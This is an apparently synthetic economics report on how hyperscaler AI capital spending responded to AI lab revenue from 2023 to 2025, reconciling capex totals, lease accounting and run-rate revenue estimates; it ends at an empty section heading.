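# How AI capital spending responded to AI revenue, 2023 to 2025

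## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Modern AI systems run in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialized chips. A few American technology companies pay for most of these data centers, and they began to spend far more on chips and buildings after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Sales of AI products also grew quickly, but from a very small base. Economists have not settled how closely the spending depended on the sales, and the answer would help predict how fast AI is likely to develop.

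*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent about $150 billion on long-lived assets in 2023, slightly less than the year before, and $381 billion in 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales were running at $2.1 billion a year at the start of 2024 and $30 billion a year at the start of 2026. Over two years, then, the two AI companies' sales grew about fourteenfold, while the five companies' spending grew to about two and a half times its earlier level. But yearly spending rose by $231 billion and yearly sales by only about $28 billion, so OpenAI and Anthropic's sales could not have covered the spending.

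### Who spends and who earns

A hyperscaler is one of the largest operators of data centers. In this report, the word means the five companies just named. Meta is unusual among them because it builds mainly for its own apps, while the others also rent computing to outsiders. An AI lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company whose main business is developing frontier AI models (the most capable ones of their time). Specialist cloud firms such as CoreWeave, often called neoclouds, own data centers filled with AI chips and rent them out.

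*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) maps how money moves through the AI industry. A consumer pays a monthly subscription for ChatGPT, or a software company pays a lab for each query its product sends to the lab's model. The lab needs computing power, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. The cloud company records that rent as revenue. It also buys servers, whose most expensive parts are AI chips from Nvidia and a few other companies, and the chipmaker records revenue too.

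AI revenue means income from selling AI products or the computing used to run them. One dollar from a customer can show up as revenue at the lab, the cloud company and the chipmaker, so adding the three together counts it three times. A revenue figure is therefore of little use unless it is clear which of these layers it covers. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach, 2026) lists four figures for 2025 that the trade press treats as the size of the AI market. The lowest is $37 billion, for what American businesses spent on generative AI, and the highest is a forecast of $1.478 trillion for all AI spending worldwide.

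In practice, the path of money from customer to chipmaker is complicated. A cloud company normally buys the chips first and rents them out for years afterward, so the customer's money repays a purchase that someone else has already financed. At Meta there may be no AI customer at all, since better recommendations keep people on Instagram longer and the return comes as advertising income. Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI between 2019 and 2023 and also sells it computing, so some of Microsoft's cloud revenue may be its own investment coming back. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that the hyperscalers do not publish a formal split between AI and ordinary cloud revenue.

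When a hyperscaler rents capacity from a neocloud such as CoreWeave, it books the payment as a running cost, and the chips count as the neocloud's investment. Wachter and Wachter estimate that four neoclouds and the lab xAI, which owns its data centers, spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025 on top of the five hyperscalers' totals.

### Measuring money going out and money coming in

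Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. Accountants record the purchase as an asset and deduct its cost from profit over several years. If a company pays $30 billion upfront for servers and writes them off evenly over five years, it reports a cost of only $6 billion a year. A company can therefore run short of cash and still look very profitable. A finance lease is a long lease that accounting rules treat much like a purchase made with borrowed money. It commits a company to future payments but takes little cash at signing. Only some capex figures include these leases.

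Hyperscalers also spend capital on things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Baseline capex is what a company would have spent without the AI boom. Researchers can't observe it, so they have to estimate it. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, describe a common method for national data on computer equipment, which is to extend the pre-2023 trend and count everything above it as AI. They warn that this method may become less reliable over time, as factors other than AI increasingly affect the gap between the data and the extended trend.

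Young companies tend to quote their revenue as a run rate, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. In a growing business, the run rate exceeds revenue over the past twelve months. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI's revenue was $1 billion in 2023, and its run rate was $1.6 billion at the end of that December. Backlog, which companies also report as remaining performance obligations, is revenue that customers have contracted to pay but the company has not yet earned. Operating cash flow is the cash a company's whole business generates before capital spending. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex paid in cash.

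Two measures compare changes in capital spending with changes in AI revenue. The marginal spending ratio is the change in capital spending divided by the change in AI revenue. The elasticity is the percentage change in capital spending that goes with a one percent change in AI revenue. If AI revenue rises from $10 billion to $20 billion while capital spending rises from $100 billion to $150 billion, the ratio is $5 of added spending per dollar of added revenue. The elasticity is 0.5 using plain percentages, or about 0.58 using logarithms, which economists prefer for changes this large. The ratio can be large while the elasticity is small when revenue starts out much smaller than spending.

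### Four explanations and the pattern each predicts

*Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* (Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen, 1988) compares the main theories of what makes companies invest. Three of the candidate explanations for the AI boom come from those theories.

The simplest explanation is that **companies spend what they earn**. A firm can build with its own cash or raise money from lenders and shareholders, who charge more because they know less than managers do about how good a project is. A firm with promising projects and little cash therefore builds less than it would like, and each extra dollar of income lets it build more. If this explains the AI boom, capex should rise after income rises and at a similar pace. New borrowing should not make up for a bad year, so a fall in income should cut spending even when the outlook has not changed. For a hyperscaler, though, income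 means operating cash flow from advertising, shopping and office software as well as AI, so its spending could follow cash closely while depending very little on AI revenue. The distinction matters less at a lab, where nearly all sales are AI sales.

Another possibility is that **companies add capacity in proportion to present demand**, a theory known as the accelerator. Suppose a cloud company needs $3 of equipment for each dollar of yearly sales. If sales rise by $10 billion in each of two years, it buys $30 billion of equipment each year. If they rise by only $5 billion in the third year, it buys $15 billion. Apart from replacing worn-out machines, investment follows the change in revenue rather than its level, so spending falls when sales growth slows. The theory also predicts that data centers will be full before each round of building. Carpinelli and colleagues judge that existing AI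 infrastructure was running broadly at full capacity. This fits the theory, but while chips were scarce, a company building for customers it hoped to win later could also have had full data centers. Backlog is hard to count as present demand because a signed contract for 2028 is partly demand and partly a forecast that the customer will be able to pay.

Companies may instead **invest on expected returns**. James Tobin gave this idea its standard form in *A General Equilibrium Approach To Monetary Theory* (1969), where he argued that the pace of investment should be related, "if to anything", to q, the value of capital relative to the cost of replacing it. If a data center costs $1 billion to build and the stock market would value it at $1.5 billion, the owners gain by building another, and they should keep building until the gap closes. Wachter and Wachter state the same idea as a rule: firms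 invest until the expected yearly product of one more unit of capital equals the return that investors require plus depreciation. With a required return of 10 percent and equipment that loses 20 percent of its value a year, a $100 chip must be expected to produce $30 a year. Current revenue is not part of this calculation, so spending can rise before sales do, and it should react to share prices, interest rates and news about future demand. AI revenue still matters as evidence of that demand. A surprisingly good quarter might raise investment by far more than the cash it brought in, while a good quarter that managers had already expected should not change investment. Testing this is hard because the theory concerns the value of the next data center, and the market value of Amazon or Alphabet mostly reflects its existing businesses.

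Finally, **a common cause, most obviously better models, may raise both revenue and spending**. A model that can write working software attracts paying customers and also persuades companies that more computing will be worth owning. You and Bye ask whether coding agents, which became much more useful around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025, set off the labs' burst of sales in 2026. If better models drive both, revenue and spending should both turn upward after an advance in capability, and which rises first depends on whether customers or builders react faster. Extra revenue unrelated to better models would not change spending.

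These explanations can be true at the same time. Cash might limit how much a company can build, while how much it builds within that limit depends on its expectations. Income would then appear irrelevant for years and suddenly matter a great deal.

### Correlation, prediction and causal response

OpenAI's computing capacity and revenue both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by the company's finance chief (Friar, 2026), reports capacity of 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Annual recurring revenue (a run rate for repeat business) was $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion in the same years. Friar argues that each increases the other, because more computing lets OpenAI serve more customers and revenue pays for the next round of computing. Three years of figures are too few to separate those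 two effects, or to separate either from the effect of better models on both capacity and revenue. Friar also writes that OpenAI has to commit to computing years in advance, so the capacity that arrived in 2025 can hardly have been a response to sales in 2025.

One quantity predicts another if it helps to forecast the other's later values. For example, *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) compares each firm's "AI beta," a measure of its exposure to AI, as of September 2025 with its capital spending over the following three fiscal quarters. Controlling for the previous year's spending, firms with a beta one standard deviation higher spent about 9.6 percent more. AI beta therefore helps to forecast spending, but this result does not show how changing a firm's exposure would affect its spending, because investors may simply have known which firms were planning to build.

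The causal response of spending to revenue is how much spending would change if revenue changed and everything else stayed the same. Economic models of AI growth need this quantity for their feedback strength, which is the extra AI investment that one extra dollar of AI revenue causes. A modeler uses it to estimate, for example, how much less companies would build if sales were $10 billion lower.

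A line of algebra shows how a correlation can mislead here. Let investment *I* depend on revenue *R* and on the quality of models *Z*:

*I* = *a* + *bR* + *cZ*

The feedback strength is *b*. A researcher who cannot measure *Z* and fits a line to *I* and *R* alone will on average find a slope of *b* + *cd*, where *d* is how much higher *Z* tends to be for each extra dollar of *R*. If better models go with higher sales and also encourage building, *c* and *d* are both positive and the slope is steeper than *b*. It can be steep even when *b* is zero. A forecast that used this slope as the feedback strength would then show building collapsing after a fall in sales, when the fall would actually have no effect on building.

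Research on ordinary companies shows how hard *b* is to interpret. Fazzari and colleagues studied American manufacturers from 1970 to 1984, using Tobin's q to control for investment opportunities. An extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 46 cents of extra investment among firms that kept most of their earnings, and 23 cents among mature firms that paid high dividends. They inferred that the first group needed the cash. Kaplan and Zingales (1995), in *Do Financing Constraints Explain Why Investment is Correlated with Cash Flow?*, re-examined the 49 firms in the first group and found doubts about their access to funds in only 15 percent of the yearly records. Within that group, the firms that seemed less short of money had the stronger link between cash flow and investment. A high coefficient therefore does not establish that a company is waiting for its income before it builds,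 a caution that is quite relevant to companies as rich as the hyperscalers.

A better test needs a change in income that is unrelated to the investment in question. The 1986 fall in the oil price came close, because it reduced oil companies' cash without making their chemical plants or shops any less promising. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, found that these companies cut investment in their non-oil businesses relative to others in the same industries. Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, objected that most of the companies had plenty of cash and few behaved as if a shortage was holding them back. An equivalent test for AI would check whether Meta, say, cut its data center plans after a sudden slump in advertising income that was unconnected with AI.

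### Why the answer matters

Progress in AI has relied on fast growth in computing, which depends on continued spending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut investment sharply if it fails to generate revenue, and that the fivefold yearly growth in the computing used to train leading models would then slow substantially. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modeled how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time it takes a person. If OpenAI's computing grows as the company projects, their model has AI completing month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. The model assumes that AI cannot keep speeding up its own software research without more chips, so the delay could be much shorter if it can.

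The four explanations imply different timing for such a slowdown. If companies can spend only what AI has already earned, a year of weak sales reduces chip orders almost at once, so revenue would give warning of the slowdown. If they spend based on what they expect AI to earn, they may not cut spending after a weak year, provided managers, shareholders and lenders still expect strong sales later. Spending could also fall while sales are rising. Soto and colleagues note that a marked slowdown in building might mean that companies had met the demand for infrastructure or had lowered their estimate of its returns, and that financing conditions could also contribute.

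Lenders are becoming more important to that last possibility. The Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) predicts that firms will turn from operating cash flow to debt as their plans grow, and says the boom's survival depends on high earnings that AI firms have yet to deliver. In one deal, investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to finance computing systems that Anthropic will lease. Econbrowser's *Pecking Order and AI Capex Spending* (2026) notes that higher bond yields barely affected the hyperscalers when they could pay from their own funds. Now that they borrow, a rise in yields could slow building even in a year of excellent AI sales.

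## How AI capital spending is measured

None of the five hyperscalers publishes a figure for its AI capital spending. Researchers start with each company's total capital spending, which it has to disclose to investors, and then estimate how much of it went to AI. They disagree about both the total and the AI share. Published totals for 2025 range from $381 billion to almost $500 billion, and the AI share is even less certain.

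### Three counts of total spending

Wachter and Wachter took their totals from the cash-flow statements in the companies' annual reports. In billions of dollars, they are:

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 |

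The dip in 2023 came from Amazon and Meta, while the other three companies together raised their spending from $60 billion to $69 billion. The total then grew by 51 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* gives a higher total for the same five companies, close to half a trillion dollars in 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI added the cash that each company paid for property and equipment to the value of the finance leases that began that quarter. It then fitted a constant growth rate to the period from the second quarter of 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, to the end of 2025. The best fit was 72 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 66 to 78 percent.

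That interval doesn't account for the choice of starting date, which matters a good deal because 2023 was a slow year. Wachter and Wachter's totals grew by 59 percent a year from 2023 to 2025 but only 35 percent a year from 2022 to 2025.

The third count comes from Platformonomics, a blog that has tallied technology companies' capex every year for a decade. Its *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* leaves out Oracle and includes finance leases. The total for the other four companies is $251 billion for 2024 and $416 billion for 2025.

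### Why the totals differ

Much of the disagreement is about leases. Suppose a company takes a ten-year finance lease on a data center worth $10 billion. Epoch AI counts the full $10 billion in the quarter when the lease begins. A count of cash purchases never includes it, because the repayments appear in a different part of the accounts. Meta defines capex as cash purchases plus repayments on finance leases, so the $10 billion would enter gradually over ten years. Epoch AI's method is the best of these for measuring new capacity, but Epoch AI uses cash purchases alone when it compares spending with the cash a business generates.

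Whether finance leases are counted matters most at Microsoft. The cash-flow line that Wachter and Wachter use for Microsoft excludes them, although Wachter and Wachter write that it includes them, unlike the other companies' lines. Microsoft (2026) told investors that its capex in the last quarter of 2025 was $37.5 billion, that it had paid $29.9 billion in cash for property and equipment, and that finance leases came to $6.7 billion. The cash-flow line in Microsoft's *Form 10-Q* (2026) is also $29.9 billion for that quarter, so it contains only the cash. The $381 billion total therefore leaves out Microsoft's finance leases, which Platformonomics puts at $29 billion for 2025.

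Accounting years cause another gap. Microsoft's year ends in June and Oracle's in May, and Wachter and Wachter assign each to the calendar year in which it ends. Their 2025 column therefore omits the second half of 2025 for Microsoft and the last seven months for Oracle, when both were spending much more than a year earlier. Microsoft paid $64.6 billion in the year to June 2025. Its total for calendar 2025 was $83.1 billion, which subtracts the $30.7 billion it paid in the second half of 2024 and adds the $49.3 billion it paid in the second half of 2025. Epoch AI puts Oracle's capex at about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, compared with $21 billion in the table above.

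These adjustments are enough to get from Wachter and Wachter's total for 2025 to that of Platformonomics (in billions of dollars, rounded):

| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Wachter and Wachter's total | | 381 |
| Remove Meta's repayments on finance leases | −3 | 379 |
| Move Microsoft to the calendar year | +19 | 397 |
| Move Oracle to roughly the calendar year | +14 | 411 |
| Add new finance leases at Microsoft and Amazon | +32 | 443 |
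| Restore Meta's repayments and add Microsoft's remaining capex | +8 | 451 |
| Remove Oracle | −35 | 416 |

Microsoft's remaining capex, about $6 billion, is probably equipment it had received but not yet paid for, which its own definition of capex includes. Epoch AI leaves out this equipment but adds new finance leases at Meta and Oracle, so its total should be somewhat above $443 billion.

The most useful starting point for estimating AI spending is the $451 billion figure, which covers all five companies and includes leases. The matching total for 2024 is about $262 billion. Platformonomics' growth rates imply that Microsoft spent about $29 billion in 2022 and $41 billion in 2023, which puts the five companies' total at a little over $160 billion in both years. On this broader measure, spending grew about 67 percent a year from 2023 to 2025.

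Amazon's total needs one more correction because it includes spending on warehouses, delivery vehicles and satellites. Platformonomics attributes $96.5 billion of Amazon's $134.7 billion in 2025 to Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, and says that treating the whole amount as data center spending is the most common error in this field. The split is not exact. OpenCapital's *Property, plant, and equipment additions* gives the same figure for AWS but $43.5 billion for the retail businesses, about $5 billion more than the remainder in Platformonomics' figures. Amazon's *Segment Information* says the company divides its computing equipment among its businesses by use. The retail share therefore includes some servers, possibly even AI servers used for the online shop.

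Counting more companies raises the total again. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) covers 20 cloud and internet companies, which spent $127 billion in the second quarter of 2025, 72 percent more than a year earlier. That growth rate is close to Epoch AI's, so adding smaller companies changes the total more than the growth rate.

### Separating AI from everything else

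The simplest method is to **subtract a flat baseline**, counting everything the companies spent above their 2022 level as AI spending. This assumes that without AI their spending would have stayed at that level. With Wachter and Wachter's totals, the method gives $71 billion of AI spending in 2024 and $226 billion in 2025. With totals that include leases and cover calendar years, it gives about $100 billion and $289 billion.

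For 2023 the same method gives roughly zero AI spending, which can't be right. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's data center revenue as $15.0 billion in the year to January 2023 and $47.5 billion in the year after. The hyperscalers were buying far more AI chips while their total spending stayed flat, so they must have cut back on other things. A flat baseline misses that shift because it assumes other spending didn't change. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge the related problem that their 2022 figure mixes early AI spending with warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud servers.

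Researchers can also **extrapolate the trend from before 2023**, a method that Soto and colleagues describe for national data. For the hyperscalers, a reasonable assumption is that ordinary capex would have grown as fast as revenue, which was about 10 percent a year according to Synergy Research Group. A baseline that starts at $162 billion in 2022 and grows at that rate reaches $196 billion in 2024 and $216 billion in 2025. The rest of their capex, about $66 billion in 2024 and $235 billion in 2025, is the estimate of AI spending.

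The companies in Synergy's wider group spent a little under 9 percent of their revenue on capex in 2021. At 9 percent, their capex in the second quarter of 2025 would have been $65 billion on revenue of $720 billion. They actually spent $127 billion, so about half of their capex was above the old ratio. The trend method also assigns about half of the five hyperscalers' 2025 spending to AI. For 2023, however, it is even worse than a flat baseline because its estimate of AI spending is negative.

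A third method avoids baselines by counting chip purchases. Nvidia regularly tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI combined those statements with analysts' estimates for each buyer and checked the results for Microsoft and Meta against their capex. It concluded that the top five hyperscalers accounted for around half of Nvidia's sales of leading AI chips from 2023 to 2025, and for more than 55 percent of its data center revenue in 2025.

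The hyperscalers' half of the $47.5 billion in Nvidia sales comes to about $24 billion of chips in 2023. A data center also needs a building, cooling and a power supply. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that computing equipment costs about $28 billion per gigawatt, while the building and its power connections cost about $13 billion. At those prices, equipment is roughly two-thirds of the total, so $24 billion of chips implies about $36 billion of AI spending in 2023. The same calculation gives about $80 billion for 2024 and about $184 billion for 2025, which includes the $12 billion to $13 billion that Epoch AI estimates Google spent on TPUs, its own AI chips. It gives about $11 billion for 2022 if the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales was also half that year.

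These figures are probably too low for the later years. They leave out Amazon's own Trainium chips, the chips that Microsoft and Meta bought from AMD, and much other equipment. They are also based on the assumption that companies pay for buildings and chips at the same time, but in a boom the buildings come first. Amazon had $46.6 billion of unfinished construction on its books at the end of 2024 and $71.7 billion a year later, and a count of delivered chips would miss much of that increase.

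### A worked case: Microsoft in late 2025

Some company accounts divide assets by type, which provides another check. Epoch AI used Microsoft's quarterly filings to see what the company added in the second half of 2025. The original cost of the property and equipment that Microsoft owned or held on finance leases rose by about $68 billion, from $298.6 billion to $366.1 billion. Servers, network equipment and software made up 57 percent of the increase, and buildings made up 39 percent.

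The increase isn't the same as capex, because the total also falls when Microsoft retires old machines:

*closing assets = opening assets + additions − retirements*

In those six months Microsoft paid $49.3 billion in cash and began $15.5 billion of finance leases. The amount it owed for equipment and buildings it had already received rose by $16.2 billion. Additions were therefore about $81 billion. Assets grew by $68 billion, so Microsoft must have retired about $13 billion of assets.

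Microsoft probably retired mostly servers, which wear out much sooner than buildings, so the 57 percent figure understates how much of its new spending went on computing equipment. If everything it retired was computing equipment, the share rises to about 64 percent. That is close to the roughly two-thirds of capex that Microsoft told investors went on short-lived assets, mainly chips, in the last quarter of 2025. It also fits Van Nieuwerburgh's cost split.

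The accounts separate machines from buildings fairly reliably, but they don't show which machines run AI. Microsoft also buys servers to replace old ones. Microsoft (2026) described its short-lived purchases as mainly CPUs (general-purpose processors) and GPUs (the chips that do most AI work), and said customers were using both AI and non-AI infrastructure. Counting all computing equipment as AI would therefore overstate the AI share, while leaving out the buildings would understate it.

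### Capacity that capex leaves out

A hyperscaler's capex excludes some of the computing capacity it uses. The largest excluded category is probably operating leases, which accountants treat more like rent. Epoch AI leaves them out because companies publish less detail about them. Soto and colleagues expect capex figures to increasingly understate AI investment as hyperscalers lease a growing share of their data centers.

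A company's split between finance and operating leases can also change without any change in what it builds. A lease that covers most of an asset's useful life normally counts as a finance lease. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*, Microsoft raised the assumed life of its data centers from 15 years to 25 from July 2026. A 15-year lease used to cover the building's whole assumed life and now covers 60 percent of it, so more of Microsoft's leases will become operating leases and drop out of its reported capex. The change doesn't affect the figures for 2022 to 2025, but it will complicate comparisons with later years.

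Companies have also signed leases on data centers that are not yet ready. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' commitments to such leases at more than $700 billion. Microsoft's share was $155.1 billion at the end of 2025. The payments stretch over decades, so adding these sums to a single year's capex would be wrong. Amazon had committed $96.4 billion, of which only $5.8 billion was due in 2026, according to the table in edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*. When the leases begin, measures like Epoch AI's will include the finance leases but not the operating leases.

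Meta has used a separate company to keep a large project off its own balance sheet. According to Platformonomics, Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centers in Louisiana belong to a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to own one project. Meta holds 20 percent of it, has committed to pay for using the data centers, and has guaranteed the other investors' returns in case it doesn't renew the lease. Meta records its payments as running costs, so most of the construction spending never appears in its capex, even though the data centers are being built for Meta.

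Oracle's capex is incomplete for a different reason. Some of its large customers pay in advance for chips or buy the chips themselves and provide them to Oracle. Wachter and Wachter estimate that when these contracts are at their peak, the computing equipment in Oracle's data centers could be worth 1.3 to 2 times what its reported capex suggests. Oracle also leases its buildings, so nearly all of its reported capex is for equipment.

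The hyperscalers' totals also exclude spending by the neoclouds and xAI. The company figures in Wachter and Wachter's appendix add up to $41 billion for 2025, slightly more than the $38 billion in their main text. Of that $41 billion, CoreWeave spent $21.5 billion and xAI $12.7 billion, according to audited accounts. The estimates for Crusoe and Lambda, which are privately held, are based on press reports. CoreWeave's customers record their payments to it as operating costs, so adding its capex to the hyperscalers' does not double-count any spending.

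Wachter and Wachter leave out Applied Digital and Hut 8, which lease buildings to other companies. A hyperscaler that treats such a lease as a finance lease puts the building on its own books, so adding the landlord's capex would count the building twice.

The total is well below worldwide AI investment, even with the neoclouds included. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, so their spending has probably grown somewhat faster than the world total.

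### Why labs' computing bills don't belong in the total

Adding OpenAI's cloud bill to the hyperscalers' capex would count some spending twice, because the bill is mostly rent for machines that a cloud company has already bought. Epoch AI reports that Oracle is buying all the computing equipment for OpenAI to use at the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas. Other firms own or partly own the site, and as far as Epoch AI knows, OpenAI has no stake in it. Oracle records the chips as capex, and OpenAI records its payments for using them as an operating cost.

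Suppose Oracle buys $20 billion of chips and rents them to OpenAI for $6 billion a year. The economy has gained $20 billion of chips. Adding the rent would raise measured investment to $26 billion after one year and $50 billion after five, even though the chips are the same. The rent is important for judging whether Oracle will earn its money back.

Labs' bills would also be a poor substitute for the hyperscalers' capex, since Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing is probably not used by frontier labs. A lab's spending belongs in the total only when the lab owns the equipment, as xAI does. Anthropic may soon own equipment too. It ordered $21 billion of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, but Epoch AI thinks few or none of them arrived before the end of 2025.

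### A range for AI capital spending

The central estimate in the table below combines baselines and chip counts because no single method works for every year. Baselines fail in 2023, and chip counts probably fall short once the building boom begins. For 2022 and 2023, the estimate uses chip purchases scaled up to include buildings. This gives $36 billion of AI spending in 2023 and leaves about $125 billion of other capex by the five hyperscalers. For later years, the estimate assumes that other capex grows by 10 percent a year, in line with revenue, and counts the rest as AI.

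On this estimate, AI accounts for $175 billion of the $189 billion increase in the five companies' capex in 2025. This high share is consistent with what the companies have said. Amazon, for example, attributed the $50.7 billion rise in its purchases that year primarily to AI.

The low estimate counts only what the five companies paid for Nvidia's products and, in 2025, Google's TPUs. It excludes buildings and power, so actual spending was almost certainly higher. The high estimate assumes that the hyperscalers, neoclouds and xAI bought everything Nvidia sold for data centers in 2022 and 2023. That would leave only $94 billion of other spending by the hyperscalers in 2023, and the estimate uses the same amount for 2024 and 2025. The high estimate also includes spending by the neoclouds and xAI, which would add about $4 billion to the central estimate in 2023, $17 billion in 2024 and $41 billion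 in 2025.

| AI capital spending ($ billions, rounded) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: chips only | 8 | 24 | 53 | 120 |
| Central: five hyperscalers, including leases | 11 | 36 | 125 | 300 |
| High: little other spending, neoclouds and xAI included | 23 | 71 | 185 | 400 |

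## How AI revenue is measured

Most hyperscalers have published AI revenue figures only occasionally, and in forms that are hard to compare. The best evidence comes from companies that sell little besides AI, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their yearly accounts became public only in 2026, so earlier estimates relied mostly on press reports and run rates.

### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI's audited accounts leaked in June 2026, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 (Where's Your Ed At, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*) to $13.07 billion in 2025 (Garfinkle, 2026, *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*). For 2023, the best figure is still $1 billion, from press reports that Epoch AI collected.

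Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. They show revenue of $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Sacra's *Anthropic* gives revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025.

The table below compares these figures with what the cloud companies have told investors. Amounts are in billions of dollars, except for Azure's growth, which is in percentage points.

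| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, revenue | 1.0 | 3.7 | 13.07 | Press-reported for 2023, audited (leaked) for 2024 and 2025 |
| OpenAI, annual recurring revenue | 2 | 6 | over 20 | Company-stated |
| Anthropic, revenue | 0.041 | 0.386 | 4.585 | Audited |
| Anthropic, run rate around year-end | – | 1 | 9 | Press-reported |
| CoreWeave, revenue | 0.2 | 1.9 | 5.1 | Audited |
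| Microsoft, AI run rate in the last quarter | 5 | 13 | 30 | Company-stated for 2024, estimated for 2023 and 2025 |
| Microsoft, points of Azure growth from AI | 6 (last quarter) | 13 (last quarter) | 16 (first quarter) | Company-stated |
| Amazon, AI run rate at AWS | – | "multibillion" | 15 (early 2026) | Company-stated |
| Google, cloud revenue from AI | – | "billions" in the first half | – | Company-stated |
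| Oracle, all cloud infrastructure, year to November | 5.7 | 8.4 | 13.1 | Company-stated |

For several quarters, Microsoft told investors how many percentage points AI had added to the growth of Azure, its cloud business. This figure doesn't directly show total AI revenue. In the last quarter of 2024, Azure grew 31 percent, and AI accounted for 13 of those percentage points. For every $100 of revenue Azure had in the same quarter of 2023, it had $131 a year later, and $13 of the extra $31 came from AI. Dubach reports that Azure's AI revenue grew 157 percent over the year. At that rate, a $13 increase means AI revenue rose from about $8 to about $21, or 16 percent of Azure's revenue.

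The points can be converted into dollars. Azure's revenue was just over $75 billion in the year to June 2025, or about $19 billion a quarter. Sixteen percent of that is $3 billion a quarter, or $12 billion a year, which roughly agrees with the $13 billion run rate that Microsoft announced for its AI business. Microsoft stopped publishing the points after the first quarter of 2025, but it later announced an AI run rate of $37 billion for early 2026. The 2023 estimate in the table is calculated backward from the 157 percent growth rate, and the 2025 estimate assumes steady growth between the two announced run rates.

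Amazon and Google have given vaguer figures. In 2024 Amazon said AWS's AI business had a multibillion-dollar run rate and triple-digit percentage growth. Google's parent, Alphabet, said in mid-2024 that AI products for cloud customers had already brought in billions of dollars that year. Oracle publishes its cloud infrastructure revenue every quarter but doesn't separate AI from ordinary databases and storage. Renting out AI chips probably explains much, but not all, of that revenue's growth from $5.7 billion to $13.1 billion.

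### Converting a run rate into a year's revenue

Suppose a company earns $100 million in January and grows 10 percent every month. In December it earns $285 million, so it can announce a run rate of 12 times that, or $3.4 billion. That is 60 percent higher than its revenue for the whole year, which is $2.1 billion because it earned much less in the earlier months.

The size of the gap depends on how fast the company grew. If revenue grows at a steady rate and ends the year at *G* times its starting level, then:

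*year's revenue = year-end run rate × (1 − 1/G) / ln G*

A company whose run rate triples in a year earns revenue that year equal to about 61 percent of its year-end run rate, and one that grows ninefold earns about 40 percent. An ordinary company growing 10 percent a year earns 95 percent, so the difference between revenue and run rate hardly matters.

The formula's estimates for OpenAI are close to its audited revenue. OpenAI's recurring revenue tripled to $6 billion in 2024, which implies revenue of $3.6 billion for the year, and the audited figure is $3.7 billion. RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount* reports that monthly revenue was nearly $2 billion by the end of 2025. That is a run rate of about $24 billion, four times the 2024 level. The formula gives $13.0 billion for 2025, and the audited figure is $13.07 billion.

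Assuming steady growth works less well for Anthropic, whose run rate rose from about $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. Steady growth between those points would have produced $3.6 billion of revenue, about a fifth less than the company earned. Revenue was $376 million in the first quarter and $787 million in the second, a figure Fortune (2026) reported from documents shown to investors. Sacra's totals imply about $1.38 billion in the third quarter and $2.04 billion in the fourth. Quarterly growth slowed from 109 percent in the second quarter to 48 percent in the fourth, so Anthropic reached a high level of sales earlier in the year than it would have with steady growth. Any conversion of Microsoft's run rates could be wrong by a similar amount.

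Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cautions that the labs' announced run rates are not audited revenue. Anthropic's have been fairly accurate. It announced a run rate above $5 billion for August 2025, and its annualized revenue for that quarter was $5.5 billion. But its run rate at the end of 2025 was nearly twice its revenue for the year, so using one for the other would greatly overstate what it earned.

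### Following one dollar from customer to cloud

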